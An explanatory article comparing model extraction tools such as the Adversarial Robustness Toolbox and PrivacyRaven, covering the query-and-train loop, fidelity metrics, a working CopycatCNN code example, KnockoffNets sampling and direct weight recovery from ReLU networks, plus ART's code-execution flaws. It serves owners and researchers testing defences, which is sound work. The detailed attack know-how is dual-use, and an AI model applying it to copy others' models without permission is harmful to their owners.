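# Model extraction tools and frameworks compared: supported attacks, victim interfaces and limitations

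## What model extraction tools do and how their results are measured

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. The attacker may get a second model that behaves like the first or, for some simple models, the first model's own parameters (the numbers learned in training). The model under attack is called the victim, and a model trained on its outputs is called the surrogate. Some papers call them the target and substitute, or the teacher and student.

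Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that models on commercial cloud services could be copied using their predictions. Companies such as Amazon, Google and BigML let customers upload data, train a model and offer its predictions over the web, sometimes for a fee, while the model itself could stay hidden on the server. Google's minimum price at the time was 50 US cents per 1,000 queries. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, later counted 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Open-source tools package some of these attacks so that a model's owner, or a researcher with the owner's permission, can test how good a copy an attack produces and at what cost.

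### The extraction loop

Suppose a company has trained a classifier that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy, rust and mildew. Customers upload a photograph and get back a class, perhaps with a probability for each class. The company's tester wants to know how well an outsider could copy the classifier. Most extraction tools automate some version of the following loop.

1. Choose inputs. The tester collects unlabelled leaf photographs (the query pool) and the tool draws from them, either at random or by a rule that favours informative ones. Some attacks generate their inputs instead.
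2. Query the victim. The tool sends each photograph through the victim interface, the piece of code that passes inputs to the model and reads what comes back.
3. Store the answers. Each photograph and its answer become one training example.
4. Train a surrogate on those examples, treating the victim's answers as if they were the correct labels.
5. Evaluate the surrogate on photographs that played no part in its training.

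In step 4 the usual method is to minimise the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs. If $v_k(x)$ and $s_k(x)$ are the probabilities that victim and surrogate give to class $k$, and the attack has made $B$ queries, training looks for the surrogate parameters that make

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k} v_k(x_i)\,\log s_k(x_i)$$

as small as possible. When the victim returns only a class (a hard label), $v_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others.

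Attacks differ mainly at the first and fourth steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six attacks on language models and found that all six query the victim in the same way but differ in how they acquire queries and how they train on the responses. Many attacks also repeat the steps several times. For instance, after a first round of training, the attack can look for inputs near the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small change flips the predicted class, and query the victim on those inputs to correct the surrogate's predictions.

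A few attacks skip training altogether. Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, returns the confidence $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, which rearranges to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$. Every answer is therefore one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and offset $\beta$. An input with $d$ features leaves $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries will very probably be enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues used this method on a digit-recognition model hosted by Amazon and, after 650 queries and 70 seconds, had a copy that matched it on every input they tested. (They had trained the victim themselves, in their own account.)

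### Three goals, and who has them

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates three goals for model extraction. In accuracy extraction, the surrogate should give correct answers on the victim's task. In fidelity extraction, it should give the victim's answers, right or wrong, on a chosen distribution of inputs. In functionally equivalent extraction, it should match the victim on every possible input. Recovering the exact weights is a stricter goal, and for many neural networks no set of queries can achieve it. In ReLU networks, a common type, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the outputs unchanged, so queries cannot distinguish the two sets of weights.

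The first two goals differ whenever the victim makes mistakes. If the leaf classifier mistakes drought damage for rust, a competitor who wants to run a cheaper leaf service would prefer a surrogate that gets drought damage right, while someone who wants to fool the original service needs a surrogate that makes the same mistake. Jagielski and colleagues call these motives theft and reconnaissance. Reconnaissance prepares for other attacks, many of which need full access to a model's internals. These attacks include adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them, and membership inference, which tries to establish whether a given record was in the training data. *ML-Doctor* (2021), which tests several privacy attacks side by side, likewise treats model stealing as a step toward other attacks.

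Which metric matters to a model's owner depends on the threat. An owner can also run an extraction test to find out how much a defence helps. Tramèr's team tested withholding confidence scores and found that extraction still worked but needed up to 100 times more queries. Researchers use the same tools to compare attacks and test defences. Liu's team state that their benchmark does not authorise anyone to extract a model, and that users must still respect licences, service terms and the law.

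Functional equivalence is mostly out of reach for tools that train a surrogate. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates on the same victim answers for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, varying only the randomness of training. Agreement on the test set was 93.4%. With the random starting weights and the order of the training data fixed, agreement rose only to 93.7%, and it was 65.7% on uniformly random inputs. Their alternative recovers weights directly, but it works only on networks with a single hidden layer and needs the raw class scores (logits) at 64-bit precision, which few prediction services provide.

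### What the attacker starts with

Any extraction result depends on what data the attacker has, how detailed the victim's answers are, what the attacker knows about the victim's architecture, and how many queries the attacker can make.

Oliynyk and colleagues sort the attacker's data into four grades. The best is data from the victim's distribution, such as leaf photographs from the same collection. Next is related data, such as leaf photographs from other cameras and farms. The third grade is unrelated data, such as pictures of cars and dogs. In the last, data-free extraction, the attacker has no real inputs and generates every query. The grades overlap slightly, because some attacks that are called data-free use a generator trained on real images.

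The grade of query data matters a good deal. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with three kinds of query data, but did not try unrelated images. In the results below, the victim is a ResNet-34 trained from scratch that returns only hard labels, and the surrogate is a smaller ResNet-18.

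| Query data | Fidelity, 1,000 queries | Fidelity, 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's own distribution (CIFAR-10) | 82.5% | 93.4% |
| Related (CINIC-10) | 71.5% | 89.6% |
| Generated images | 66.3% | 77.3% |

A thousand images from the victim's distribution helped the attacker more than 45,000 generated ones. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* similarly concludes that access to data from the victim's distribution matters more than other factors, including the policy for choosing queries. An owner who tests with the model's own held-out data is therefore simulating a strong attacker. This is reasonable for a worst-case test, but it is a poor guide to how well an attacker with only unrelated photographs would do.

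A victim model's answers can be, in increasing order of detail, a hard label, scores for the top few classes, confidence scores for every class, or logits. Some services also explain the prediction, which can reveal more than any of these. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, cite an experiment on handwritten digits in which a surrogate reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients (how the output changes with each pixel), compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels.

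Knowing the victim's architecture does not always help an attacker much. After 1,000 queries to a ResNet-34 victim with CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-34 surrogate reached 78.7% fidelity, which was lower than that of a smaller ResNet-18 surrogate. At 45,000 queries, the two had nearly equal fidelity. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber conclude that matching the surrogate to the complexity of the data matters more than matching it to the victim. Both surrogates started from weights pre-trained on a large public image collection, which is itself an advantage.

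The query budget is the number of inputs the attack may send. Most image experiments in the 2025 review used fewer than 50,000 queries, or at most about one per example in the victim's training set. Data-free attacks usually needed millions of queries, at least 100 per training example. Counting queries takes care because a single request for an explanation can trigger many model evaluations on the server.

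### Accuracy, fidelity and transferability

Write $v(x)$ and $s(x)$ for the classes that victim and surrogate predict, and take $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)=v(x_i)].$$

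Transferability serves the reconnaissance attacker. Take $M$ adversarial examples $x'_j$, each a slightly altered $x_j$ that changes the surrogate's prediction, and count how many change the victim's as well:

$$\text{transferability}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[v(x'_j)\neq v(x_j)].$$

The formula printed in the 2025 review appears to contain a misprint, because it compares the victim's output on $x'$ with itself. Transferability scores from different papers are hard to compare, because larger alterations fool models more easily and there is no standard size. Across 12 papers in that review, the maximum alteration size ranged from 0.01 to 0.90.

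Ten leaf photographs are enough to show how accuracy and fidelity diverge.

| Photograph | True class | Victim | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 2 | rust | rust | rust |
| 3 | mildew | mildew | mildew |
| 4 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 5 | rust | rust | rust |
| 6 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 7 | mildew | mildew | rust |
| 8 | mildew | rust | rust |
| 9 | healthy | rust | rust |
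| 10 | mildew | healthy | healthy |

The victim classifies photographs 1 to 7 of the ten correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. The surrogate agrees with it on every photograph except 7, so fidelity is 90%. But three of those nine agreements are copied mistakes, and the surrogate's accuracy is only 60%. A different surrogate that got all ten right would have 100% accuracy and 70% fidelity. Fidelity can never exceed 100% minus the gap between the two models' accuracies, because the models disagree on every input that only one of them gets right. If a tool reports higher fidelity than this, it has a bug or has used two different test sets.

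Real surrogates are worse at copying mistakes than this one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Oliynyk and colleagues, surrogates with the victim's architecture and 45,000 queries reproduced 95 to 98% of the victim's correct answers but only 21 to 51% of its wrong ones. One surrogate was more accurate than its victim (96.7% against 93.6%), with a fidelity of 93.5%.

A surrogate can also get a low but nonzero score without having learned anything. In the table above, a surrogate that labels every leaf as rust would score 20% accuracy and 40% fidelity, because rust is the true class of two photographs and the victim's answer for four. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on graphs, reports runs of a data-free attack that collapsed to predicting a single class and still counted toward its average scores.

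Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on ordinary test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The uniform inputs can expose differences that the ordinary data misses, such as those in a decision tree branch that ordinary data never reaches. For language models, two good answers seldom share their wording, so benchmarks use a text-similarity score instead of requiring an exact match.

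Metric names vary between papers, so the formula or code is a safer guide than a column label. Tramèr's team use "extraction accuracy" to mean fidelity in the sense used above. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "transferability" to mean how well a surrogate handles other tasks or data sets.

### Libraries, benchmark suites and paper code

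Extraction software comes in three forms. One is a library of reusable attack code. The user supplies the victim model, the query data and the query budget, then calls the attack as a function. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is the best-known example. A library's results describe the user's own model under the settings the user chose.

A benchmark suite adds a fixed protocol to the attack code. Liu's team, for example, run their six attacks against one victim, drawing on the same pool of queries, usually with a budget of 1,000, and test every surrogate on the same held-out data. This makes the attacks comparable, which published results rarely are. When Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 image papers by the attacker's data, answers and knowledge of the architecture, there were 24 possible combinations, and none held more than 11 papers. A suite's scores apply only to its own victims,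 so an owner who wants to know about another model has to adapt the code.

The third form is the code that accompanies a single paper, such as Steal-ML, which Tramèr's team released with their attacks on prediction services. This code is mainly for reproducing the paper's experiments. It may be the only implementation of some attacks, but users will probably have to do more of the work of connecting a new victim themselves.

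## Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: three extraction attacks in a general security library

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library for attacking and defending machine-learning models. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch. ART deals with extraction and three other threats: evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to change the model's answer; poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data; and inference, in which the attacker learns something private about that data.

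Most attacks in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox are evasion attacks. The module list in its documentation has 56 evasion entries, though some are the same attack written for several frameworks. The extraction module has three attacks. CopycatCNN and KnockoffNets train a surrogate model on the victim model's outputs, while FunctionallyEquivalentExtraction tries to calculate the victim's weights.

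| Attack | Source of its queries | Answers it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopycatCNN | Random draw from the user's pool | Hard labels are enough | Trained surrogate |
| KnockoffNets | Random or adaptive draw from the user's pool | Logits | Trained surrogate |
| FunctionallyEquivalentExtraction | Inputs it constructs itself | Precise logits | Classifier that can only predict |

### Wrapping the victim

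To run one of ART's attacks, the user first puts the model inside a wrapper, which ART calls a classifier. ART has wrappers for PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow 2, scikit-learn and several other frameworks, all with the same `predict` method. This method takes an array of inputs and returns a table with one row per input and one column per class. An extraction attack needs nothing else from the victim, so the same attack code works on a decision tree and on a large image network.

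The wrapper can also preprocess inputs. If a leaf classifier expects pixel values between 0 and 1 but the tester's photographs use 0 to 255, the setting `preprocessing=(0, 255)` subtracts 0 and divides by 255 before each prediction. Scaling mistakes are easy to miss because the victim still returns answers, and a surrogate can learn to reproduce them. Testers can catch these mistakes by measuring the wrapped victim's accuracy before the attack.

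A tester who can reach the model only over a network wraps it in `BlackBoxClassifier`, which needs a prediction function, the shape of one input and the number of classes. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) documentation, the prediction function takes an array of inputs and returns one-hot rows, which have a 1 in the column of the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. ART's example notebook, *ART BlackBox Classifier*, wraps a handwritten-digit model on IBM's cloud. Its prediction function flattens each image into 784 numbers, sends them to the service and converts the returned digit into a one-hot row. The notebook then runs an evasion attack, but the wrapped service can also be the victim in CopycatCNN.

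The prediction function can also be a stored table of inputs and labels. This lets a tester who has already paid for 10,000 answers try several surrogates on them without sending more queries. The table works for attacks that draw from a fixed pool of inputs, provided it covers the whole pool, but not for FunctionallyEquivalentExtraction, which generates new inputs as it runs. Looking up decimal numbers can also fail when two copies of an image differ by a rounding error. The `fuzzy_float_compare` option tolerates such differences but severely slows the lookup.

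`BlackBoxClassifier` can wrap the victim but not the surrogate, because the surrogate must be trained and the class's `fit` method only raises an error.

### A call to extract()

All three attacks have an `extract()` method. The following code attacks the three-class leaf classifier from the previous section. The tester supplies `leaf_service`, the untrained network `net`, its loss function and optimiser, and the photograph array `pool`.

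```python
import numpy as np
from art.attacks.extraction import CopycatCNN
from art.estimators.classification import BlackBoxClassifier, PyTorchClassifier

def query_victim(x):
    classes = leaf_service(x)      # one class number per photograph
    return np.eye(3)[classes]      # for example [0, 1, 0] for rust

victim = BlackBoxClassifier(query_victim, input_shape=(3, 224, 224), nb_classes=3)
surrogate = PyTorchClassifier(model=net, loss=loss, optimizer=optimizer,
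                              input_shape=(3, 224, 224), nb_classes=3)

attack = CopycatCNN(victim, nb_stolen=5000, batch_size_query=64,
                    batch_size_fit=64, nb_epochs=10)
stolen = attack.extract(pool, thieved_classifier=surrogate)
```

The last line runs every step of the previous section's extraction loop except the evaluation. The attack draws 5,000 photographs (the query budget, set by `nb_stolen`) at random from `pool` and passes them to the victim's `predict` method in batches of 64, which makes 79 calls to `query_victim`. It reduces each answer to a hard label, trains the surrogate for ten epochs (passes through the data) with its `fit` method, and returns the surrogate, which ART calls the thieved classifier.

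The method also accepts true labels in the argument `y`, but CopycatCNN ignores them. A second run should start from a fresh `net`. Otherwise the new surrogate starts with the old one's learned weights, and the second budget looks more effective than it is.

### CopycatCNN

CopycatCNN performs only the steps above. It accepts any classifier that ART can wrap, although its name refers to convolutional neural networks, the usual type for images.

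*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, 2018) describes the original attack, which copied three image classifiers (for facial expressions, objects and pedestrian crossings) by querying them with photographs unrelated to those tasks. Each copy reached at least 93.7% of its victim's performance, and at least 98.6% when the attacker added images from the victim's own problem area. A copy of Microsoft's Azure Emotion service reached at least 97.3%.

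These percentages compare the two models' scores on the task, so they are not fidelity, which could be lower.

A follow-up paper, also called *Copycat CNN* (2021), offers an explanation for why unrelated photographs work. It starts from an earlier finding that image networks can give over 99% confidence to pictures that people cannot recognise. A network classifies every input, however strange, and each output shows where part of its decision boundary lies. The paper's hypothesis is that enough natural images, with only hard labels, will show most of what the copy needs. The gain from relevant images in the 2018 results fits the finding by Oliynyk and colleagues that extraction is much more efficient when the query data is close to the victim's own.

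ART leaves the choice of query pool to the user. Two people can therefore report very different CopycatCNN results for the same victim if one queries it with its held-out test photographs and the other with holiday pictures.

### KnockoffNets

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) also trained surrogates on images from outside the victim's training distribution, and found that this worked even when the surrogate had a different architecture. They made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. They trained each surrogate to match the probabilities its victim returned for every class.

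In later slides from Aalto University (2019), researchers report that the attack weakens when the surrogate's architecture differs from the victim's, when the victim's answers are less detailed and when the queries are less diverse. This does not contradict the earlier results, since a weakened attack can still produce a usable copy. But those results may not carry over to a service that returns only labels.

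In ART, KnockoffNets has two sampling strategies. The default, `random`, draws images from the pool as CopycatCNN does. Both attacks also convert the victim's answers to hard labels by default. A user who runs both with default settings and equal budgets is therefore running almost the same procedure twice, and any difference in the scores is probably due to chance. Setting `use_probability=True` brings KnockoffNets closer to the method in the original paper.

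The `adaptive` strategy tries to learn which kinds of image are worth querying. The user provides labels that divide the pool into groups, such as leaf, car and dog. The labels need not match the victim's classes. The attack then treats choosing between groups as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and learns from the payouts.

Each group $z$ has a preference score $H(z)$, which starts at zero. The probability of choosing it is

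$$\pi(z)=\frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{H(z')}}.$$

At each step the attack picks a group according to these probabilities, draws an image from it, queries the victim and updates the surrogate. It then calculates a reward $r$ and compares it with the average reward so far, $\bar r$. The scores change as follows, where $z$ is the chosen group, $z'$ is any other group and $\alpha$ is a step size that shrinks as the attack chooses $z$ more often:

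$$H(z)\leftarrow H(z)+\alpha(r-\bar r)\,(1-\pi(z)),\qquad H(z')\leftarrow H(z')-\alpha(r-\bar r)\,\pi(z').$$

Suppose there are three groups with equal probabilities, and the attack picks the leaf group. The reward is 0.8, the average reward is 0.5, and $\alpha$ is 1. The leaf group's score rises from 0 to 0.2, and the other two scores fall to −0.1. The chance of picking the leaf group next rises from 33% to 40%, and the chance for each of the others drops to 30%.

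ART offers three rewards, plus the option `all`, which combines them. Here $v_k$ and $s_k$ are the probabilities that the victim and surrogate assign to class $k$, and $\bar v_k$ is the average of $v_k$ over the queries so far.

- Certainty (`cert`) is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. An image that the victim classifies confidently is more likely to resemble its training data.
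- Diversity (`div`) is $\sum_k\max(0,\,v_k-\bar v_k)$. It is large when the victim's answer favours classes that have been rare so far, and it stops the attack from sending one kind of image over and over.
- Loss (`loss`) is the cross-entropy $-\sum_k v_k\log s_k$. It favours images on which the surrogate still copies the victim badly.

For example, suppose the victim returns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its past averages are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the surrogate returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The certainty reward is then 0.5, the diversity reward is 0.2 and the loss reward is about 0.99.

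If the victim returns only hard labels, the certainty reward is 1 for every image and gives the attack no useful information, though the diversity and loss rewards still vary. Adaptive sampling is also slow, because each choice depends on the previous answers and the attack cannot send its whole budget in large batches. Orekondy and colleagues found that it used queries more efficiently in some settings but not all. For a first test, random sampling with a larger budget is probably a better use of time.

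The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.extraction* documentation has a warning about KnockoffNets: the attack assumes that both victim and surrogate return logits. To get probabilities from logits, code applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Applying softmax to values that are already probabilities flattens them. In a ten-class problem, a completely certain answer (1 for one class, 0 for the rest) would turn into 0.23 for the top class and 0.085 for each of the others. The loss reward would then push the surrogate's score toward the wrong target. If a service returns probabilities, the prediction function can pass on their logarithms instead, since softmax turns those back into the original values. (Zeros need replacing with a tiny positive number first.)

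MET, a later toolkit, includes a modified version of KnockoffNets, so results from the two tools are not interchangeable.

### FunctionallyEquivalentExtraction

ART's third attack comes from Jagielski and colleagues, whose direct recovery of weights was mentioned in the previous section. It works on a network with two dense layers. The first computes weighted sums of the inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The second computes weighted sums of the results and returns them as logits.

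Such a network is piecewise linear, so its output changes along a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, when the slope jumps. The attack looks for these jumps and calculates the weights from their size.

The smallest example has one input and one neuron:

$$f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x-4)+1.$$

The neuron is off below $x=2$, where the output stays at 1. Above 2, the output rises with slope 6. An attacker who can only query $f$ can find the kink without scanning every value of $x$:

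1. Query two points close together near $x=0$. The output is 1 at both, so the left-hand line is $y=1$.
2. Query two points close together near $x=5$. The output at 5 is 19 and the slope is 6, so the right-hand line is $y=6x-11$.
3. Calculate where the lines meet. Setting $6x-11=1$ gives $x=2$.
4. Query $x=2$. The output is 1, as both lines predict, so the range very probably contains a single kink. A different output would mean that there was more than one, and the attacker would split the range and try again.

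Five queries give the exact position. A plain binary search would need a new query for each extra bit of precision.

The slope changes by 6 at the kink, which is the product of the neuron's outgoing weight, 3, and its incoming weight, 2. The attacker cannot use queries to determine the two weights separately, because $6\max(0,\,x-2)+1$ gives the same output as the original network on every input. The attacker can therefore set the incoming weight to 1 and the outgoing weight to 6.

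With more inputs, the unknown outgoing weight cancels out of the ratio between slope changes. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=3\max(0,\,2x_1-5x_2-4)+1$ and start from a point on the kink. Crossing the kink in the $x_1$ direction changes the slope by 6, and crossing it in the $x_2$ direction changes the slope by 15, so the second weight is 2.5 times as large as the first, ignoring signs. To compare the signs, the attacker crosses in both directions at once. The slope changes by 9 (15 − 6) rather than 21 (15 + 6), so the weights have opposite signs.

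The kink alone does not show on which side of it the neuron is on. In the one-input example, $3\max(0,\,4-2x)+1$ also has a kink at 2 where the slope increases by 6, but its neuron is on to the left of the kink and off to the right. With a single neuron, one more query distinguishes the two functions: at $x=1$ the original gives 1 and the mirrored one gives 7. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the others change the output on both sides and hide the difference. The attack therefore finds an input where every neuron is at its switching point, then moves in a direction that affects only one of them. The output changes on the side where that neuron is on. Such directions generally exist when the network has more inputs than hidden neurons, which the original attack assumes.

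The attacker can then easily recover the second layer's weights with ordinary least squares, because the logits are weighted sums of the hidden neurons' outputs, which the attacker now knows for any input. In the one-input example, $f(2)=1$ gives the offset and $f(3)=7$ gives the outgoing weight of 6.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the method on networks that recognize handwritten digits. For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copy's predictions matched the victim's on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, they differed on two. The attack used about 12 queries per parameter, or roughly 150,000 for the smallest network and 1.2 million for the largest. It found the first layer without real images, and the networks' accuracy made no difference.

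However, about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong. A wrong weight also gives the neuron a wrong offset, which affects every input, even those where the weight itself plays no part. In one network with 128 neurons, agreement fell to 80%. The team raised it to 99.75% by holding the recovered first-layer weights fixed and training the rest of the network on the victim's answers.

The method needs 64-bit logits because of rounding. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000005 apart. If the attacker estimates a slope from two outputs near 7, at inputs 0.0001 apart, rounding alone can change the estimate by 0.005. With inputs a hundred times closer together, the error could reach 0.5, making the estimate useless for a slope of 6. At 64-bit precision, these errors are around a billion times smaller. A tester should check that the framework, the wrapper and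 any code in between keep 64-bit values.

ART lets the user set many of the numerical parameters through `extract()`. `delta_0` is the first step size in the search for kinks (0.05 by default), and `rel_diff_slope` is the relative slope difference used to recognise one (0.00001 by default). `fraction_true` is the share of the outputs that must meet the criteria for a kink, 0.3 by default, or three logits in a ten-class model. The user can also give the number of neurons in the first layer, which the model's owner knows but an outsider may have to guess. There is no query budget, so anyone who wants to know how many queries the attack makes has to count them separately.

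This attack cannot extract the leaf classifier or any other convolutional or deeper network. Other attacks can target deeper networks, but their code comes with individual papers. This attack also fails against services that return only labels, and Jagielski and colleagues note that altering or withholding some of the probabilities defeats it. It is mainly useful to researchers, and to owners of small networks who are deciding whether to return raw scores.

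If the attack succeeds, it returns a `BlackBoxClassifier`. The user can get predictions from this copy but cannot train it further or pass it to the evasion attacks that need gradients. To test transferability, the user must first rebuild the network from the recovered weights in an ordinary framework.

### Settings and measurements

ART's default values are placeholders. Both surrogate-training attacks start with `nb_stolen=1`, so a user who changes nothing sends one query and trains the surrogate on one labelled image for ten epochs. The surrogate will probably predict the same class for almost every input, and the user could mistake its low score for evidence that the victim is hard to copy. By comparison, Orekondy (2019) ran Knockoff Nets with budgets from 1,000 to 100,000 queries.

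The default batch size is 1 for both querying and training. With 50,000 queries and ten epochs, that means 500,000 weight updates, compared with 7,820 at batch size 64. It also means 50,000 separate calls to the prediction function, which is slow if each call goes over a network.

The setting `use_probability` controls whether ART passes the surrogate only the top class of each victim answer (`False`, the default) or the whole row of outputs (`True`). The documentation doesn't describe the setting, and its entry for CopycatCNN still says surrogates are "always trained on one-hot labels", which is true only of the default. Before relying on `True`, a tester should check that the values in the row are probabilities, not logits, and that the surrogate's wrapper doesn't turn them back into class numbers before training. If the victim is a `BlackBoxClassifier` that returns one-hot rows, the setting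 makes no difference.

The `use_probability` setting can greatly affect a test of defences. ART's wrappers accept defences that modify a model's outputs, for example by rounding the probabilities, so the model's owner can run the same attack with and without one. Rounding rarely changes which class has the highest probability, so with `use_probability=False` the surrogate gets nearly the same labels in both runs. The defence then looks ineffective, even if it would hinder an attacker who used the probabilities.

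None of the attacks reports how good the copy is. According to the documentation, `extract()` returns a classifier and nothing else. Fidelity on a set of held-out photographs called `test` takes one more statement:

```python
fidelity = np.mean(stolen.predict(test).argmax(axis=1)
                   == victim.predict(test).argmax(axis=1))
```

Replacing the victim's predictions with the true classes gives accuracy. If photographs in `test` are also in `pool`, the score will partly reflect memorised answers. A third-party package, described in pepr's *ART Extraction Attacks*, adds some of this evaluation to CopycatCNN and KnockoffNets. It keeps separate lists of records for the attack and for evaluation, and reports the surrogate's accuracy overall and for each class. Its listed results don't include agreement with the victim, so users who want to measure fidelity still have to calculate it.

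### Releases and security flaws

Version 1.20.1, released on 7 July 2025, was still the latest in June 2026, according to the download statistics on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page and the release list on releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The code was last changed on 12 December 2025, according to OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page, an automated and less reliable source. People still use the library a good deal, with about 27,700 downloads in the 30 days before the June count, although that figure includes automated builds.

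The June 2026 documentation for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.extraction* module lists the same three attacks, with the same arguments and defaults, as an April 2024 copy. This makes old experiments easier to repeat, but the module lacks newer methods, such as the data-free attacks that generate their own images.

Version 1.20.0 removed support for the older frameworks TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. ART's documentation still lists both as supported. An owner whose model uses either framework can install version 1.19.2 or earlier, or keep the current version and wrap the model in a `BlackBoxClassifier`, which needs only a prediction function.

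In May 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), which describes a flaw in all ART versions through 1.20.1. The flaw is in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on clusters of computers. The component loads saved PyTorch models with `torch.load()` but omits the option `weights_only=True`. Without that option, a model file can contain arbitrary Python objects that can run an attacker's code when loaded. An attacker must be able to put a malicious file where the component will load it, or redirect the component to one.

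The same component has two related flaws. In one, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail*, it runs Python's `eval()` on text that users supply as the names of a loss function and an optimiser. In the other, it runs `eval()` on two command-line arguments. These two flaws and the loading flaw are each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in the vulnerability history on releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. Red Hat (2026) had entered no fixed version for the loading flaw in its bug tracker by 8 July 2026, and there was no release after 1.20.1, so upgrading was not yet a remedy.

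The extraction attacks are in a different part of the library from the Kubeflow component, so calling `extract()` from an ordinary script does not run the vulnerable code. Anyone who uses that component should not let untrusted people supply its model files or arguments. The loading problem can also arise in a tester's own scripts, because extraction tests often begin by loading a victim model that someone else saved. Setting `weights_only=True` when loading the model is a sensible precaution.

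## PrivacyRaven: extraction from labels alone

ART's surrogate-training attacks ignore confidence scores by default. PrivacyRaven, a Python library for privacy attacks on deep-learning models, gives its simulated attacker only labels. Suha Hussain built it as an intern at the security company Trail of Bits, which announced it in *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020). The announcement covers model extraction, membership inference and model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data. The last two start by extracting a surrogate.

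The announcement's example is a hospital model that detects bleeding in brain scans and outputs only yes or no. An outsider can send it scans and see the outputs, but gets no probabilities, gradients or parameters. Trail of Bits assumes this level of access in every attack.

### The victim as a function

The victim interface is a single Python function that takes inputs and returns labels. The function can run a local model in any framework or call a web service. The tester of the leaf classifier could probably reuse `leaf_service` with little change. PrivacyRaven needs only the predicted classes rather than the one-hot rows ART needed, though the function may have to convert the classes to PyTorch tensors.

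If the service returns scores, the function has to discard them. A response of 70% rust, 20% mildew and 10% healthy becomes "rust", and so does a response of 99% rust.

### Synthesis, training and retraining

Trail of Bits divided extraction into three phases in PrivacyRaven, so that a user could combine the queries from one paper with the training method from another. Most security tools implement each extraction attack separately.

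1. Synthesis: a component called a synthesizer prepares the inputs and collects the victim's labels. The inputs can be ordinary public images, despite the name, or the synthesizer can generate them, for example as adversarial examples.
2. Training: the library trains a first surrogate on the labelled inputs. Its architecture can differ from the victim's.
3. Retraining: the attack selects a subset of the data and trains the surrogate again. This phase is optional.

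For the leaf classifier, synthesis could mean labelling 5,000 photographs from the web. Retraining could then focus on those that are hardest for the surrogate to classify. The scheme doesn't cover attacks that calculate a network's weights, such as ART's FunctionallyEquivalentExtraction, which needs logits anyway.

The retraining phase was still missing seven months after the announcement. *Add more model extraction attacks* (suhacker1, 2021), a request posted from Hussain's GitHub account, listed two attacks as blocked until someone added retraining and subset sampling. The request was still open in January 2025, so users should expect one round of queries and one round of training.

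### Three interfaces

PrivacyRaven has three interfaces for starting an attack. In the core interface, the user sets each parameter. The specific interface runs a ready-made configuration from a published paper, and the cohesive interface runs every available attack on one model. suhacker1 wanted each new attack to work in all three, with its components available separately in the core interface.

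The cohesive interface is convenient for a first test, but it can only run the library's few finished extraction attacks. A poor surrogate from this interface is therefore weak evidence that the victim is hard to copy.

### The published example

The project's README, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms reproduces, has a complete extraction example. The victim is a small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The queries come from EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters in the same format.

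The script trains the victim, wraps it in a query function and downloads EMNIST. It then creates a `ModelExtractionAttack` object with these settings:

| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Query limit | 200 | Query budget |
| Victim input shape | (1, 28, 28, 1) | 28 × 28 pixels, with the single grey channel last |
| Number of targets | 10 | One class per digit |
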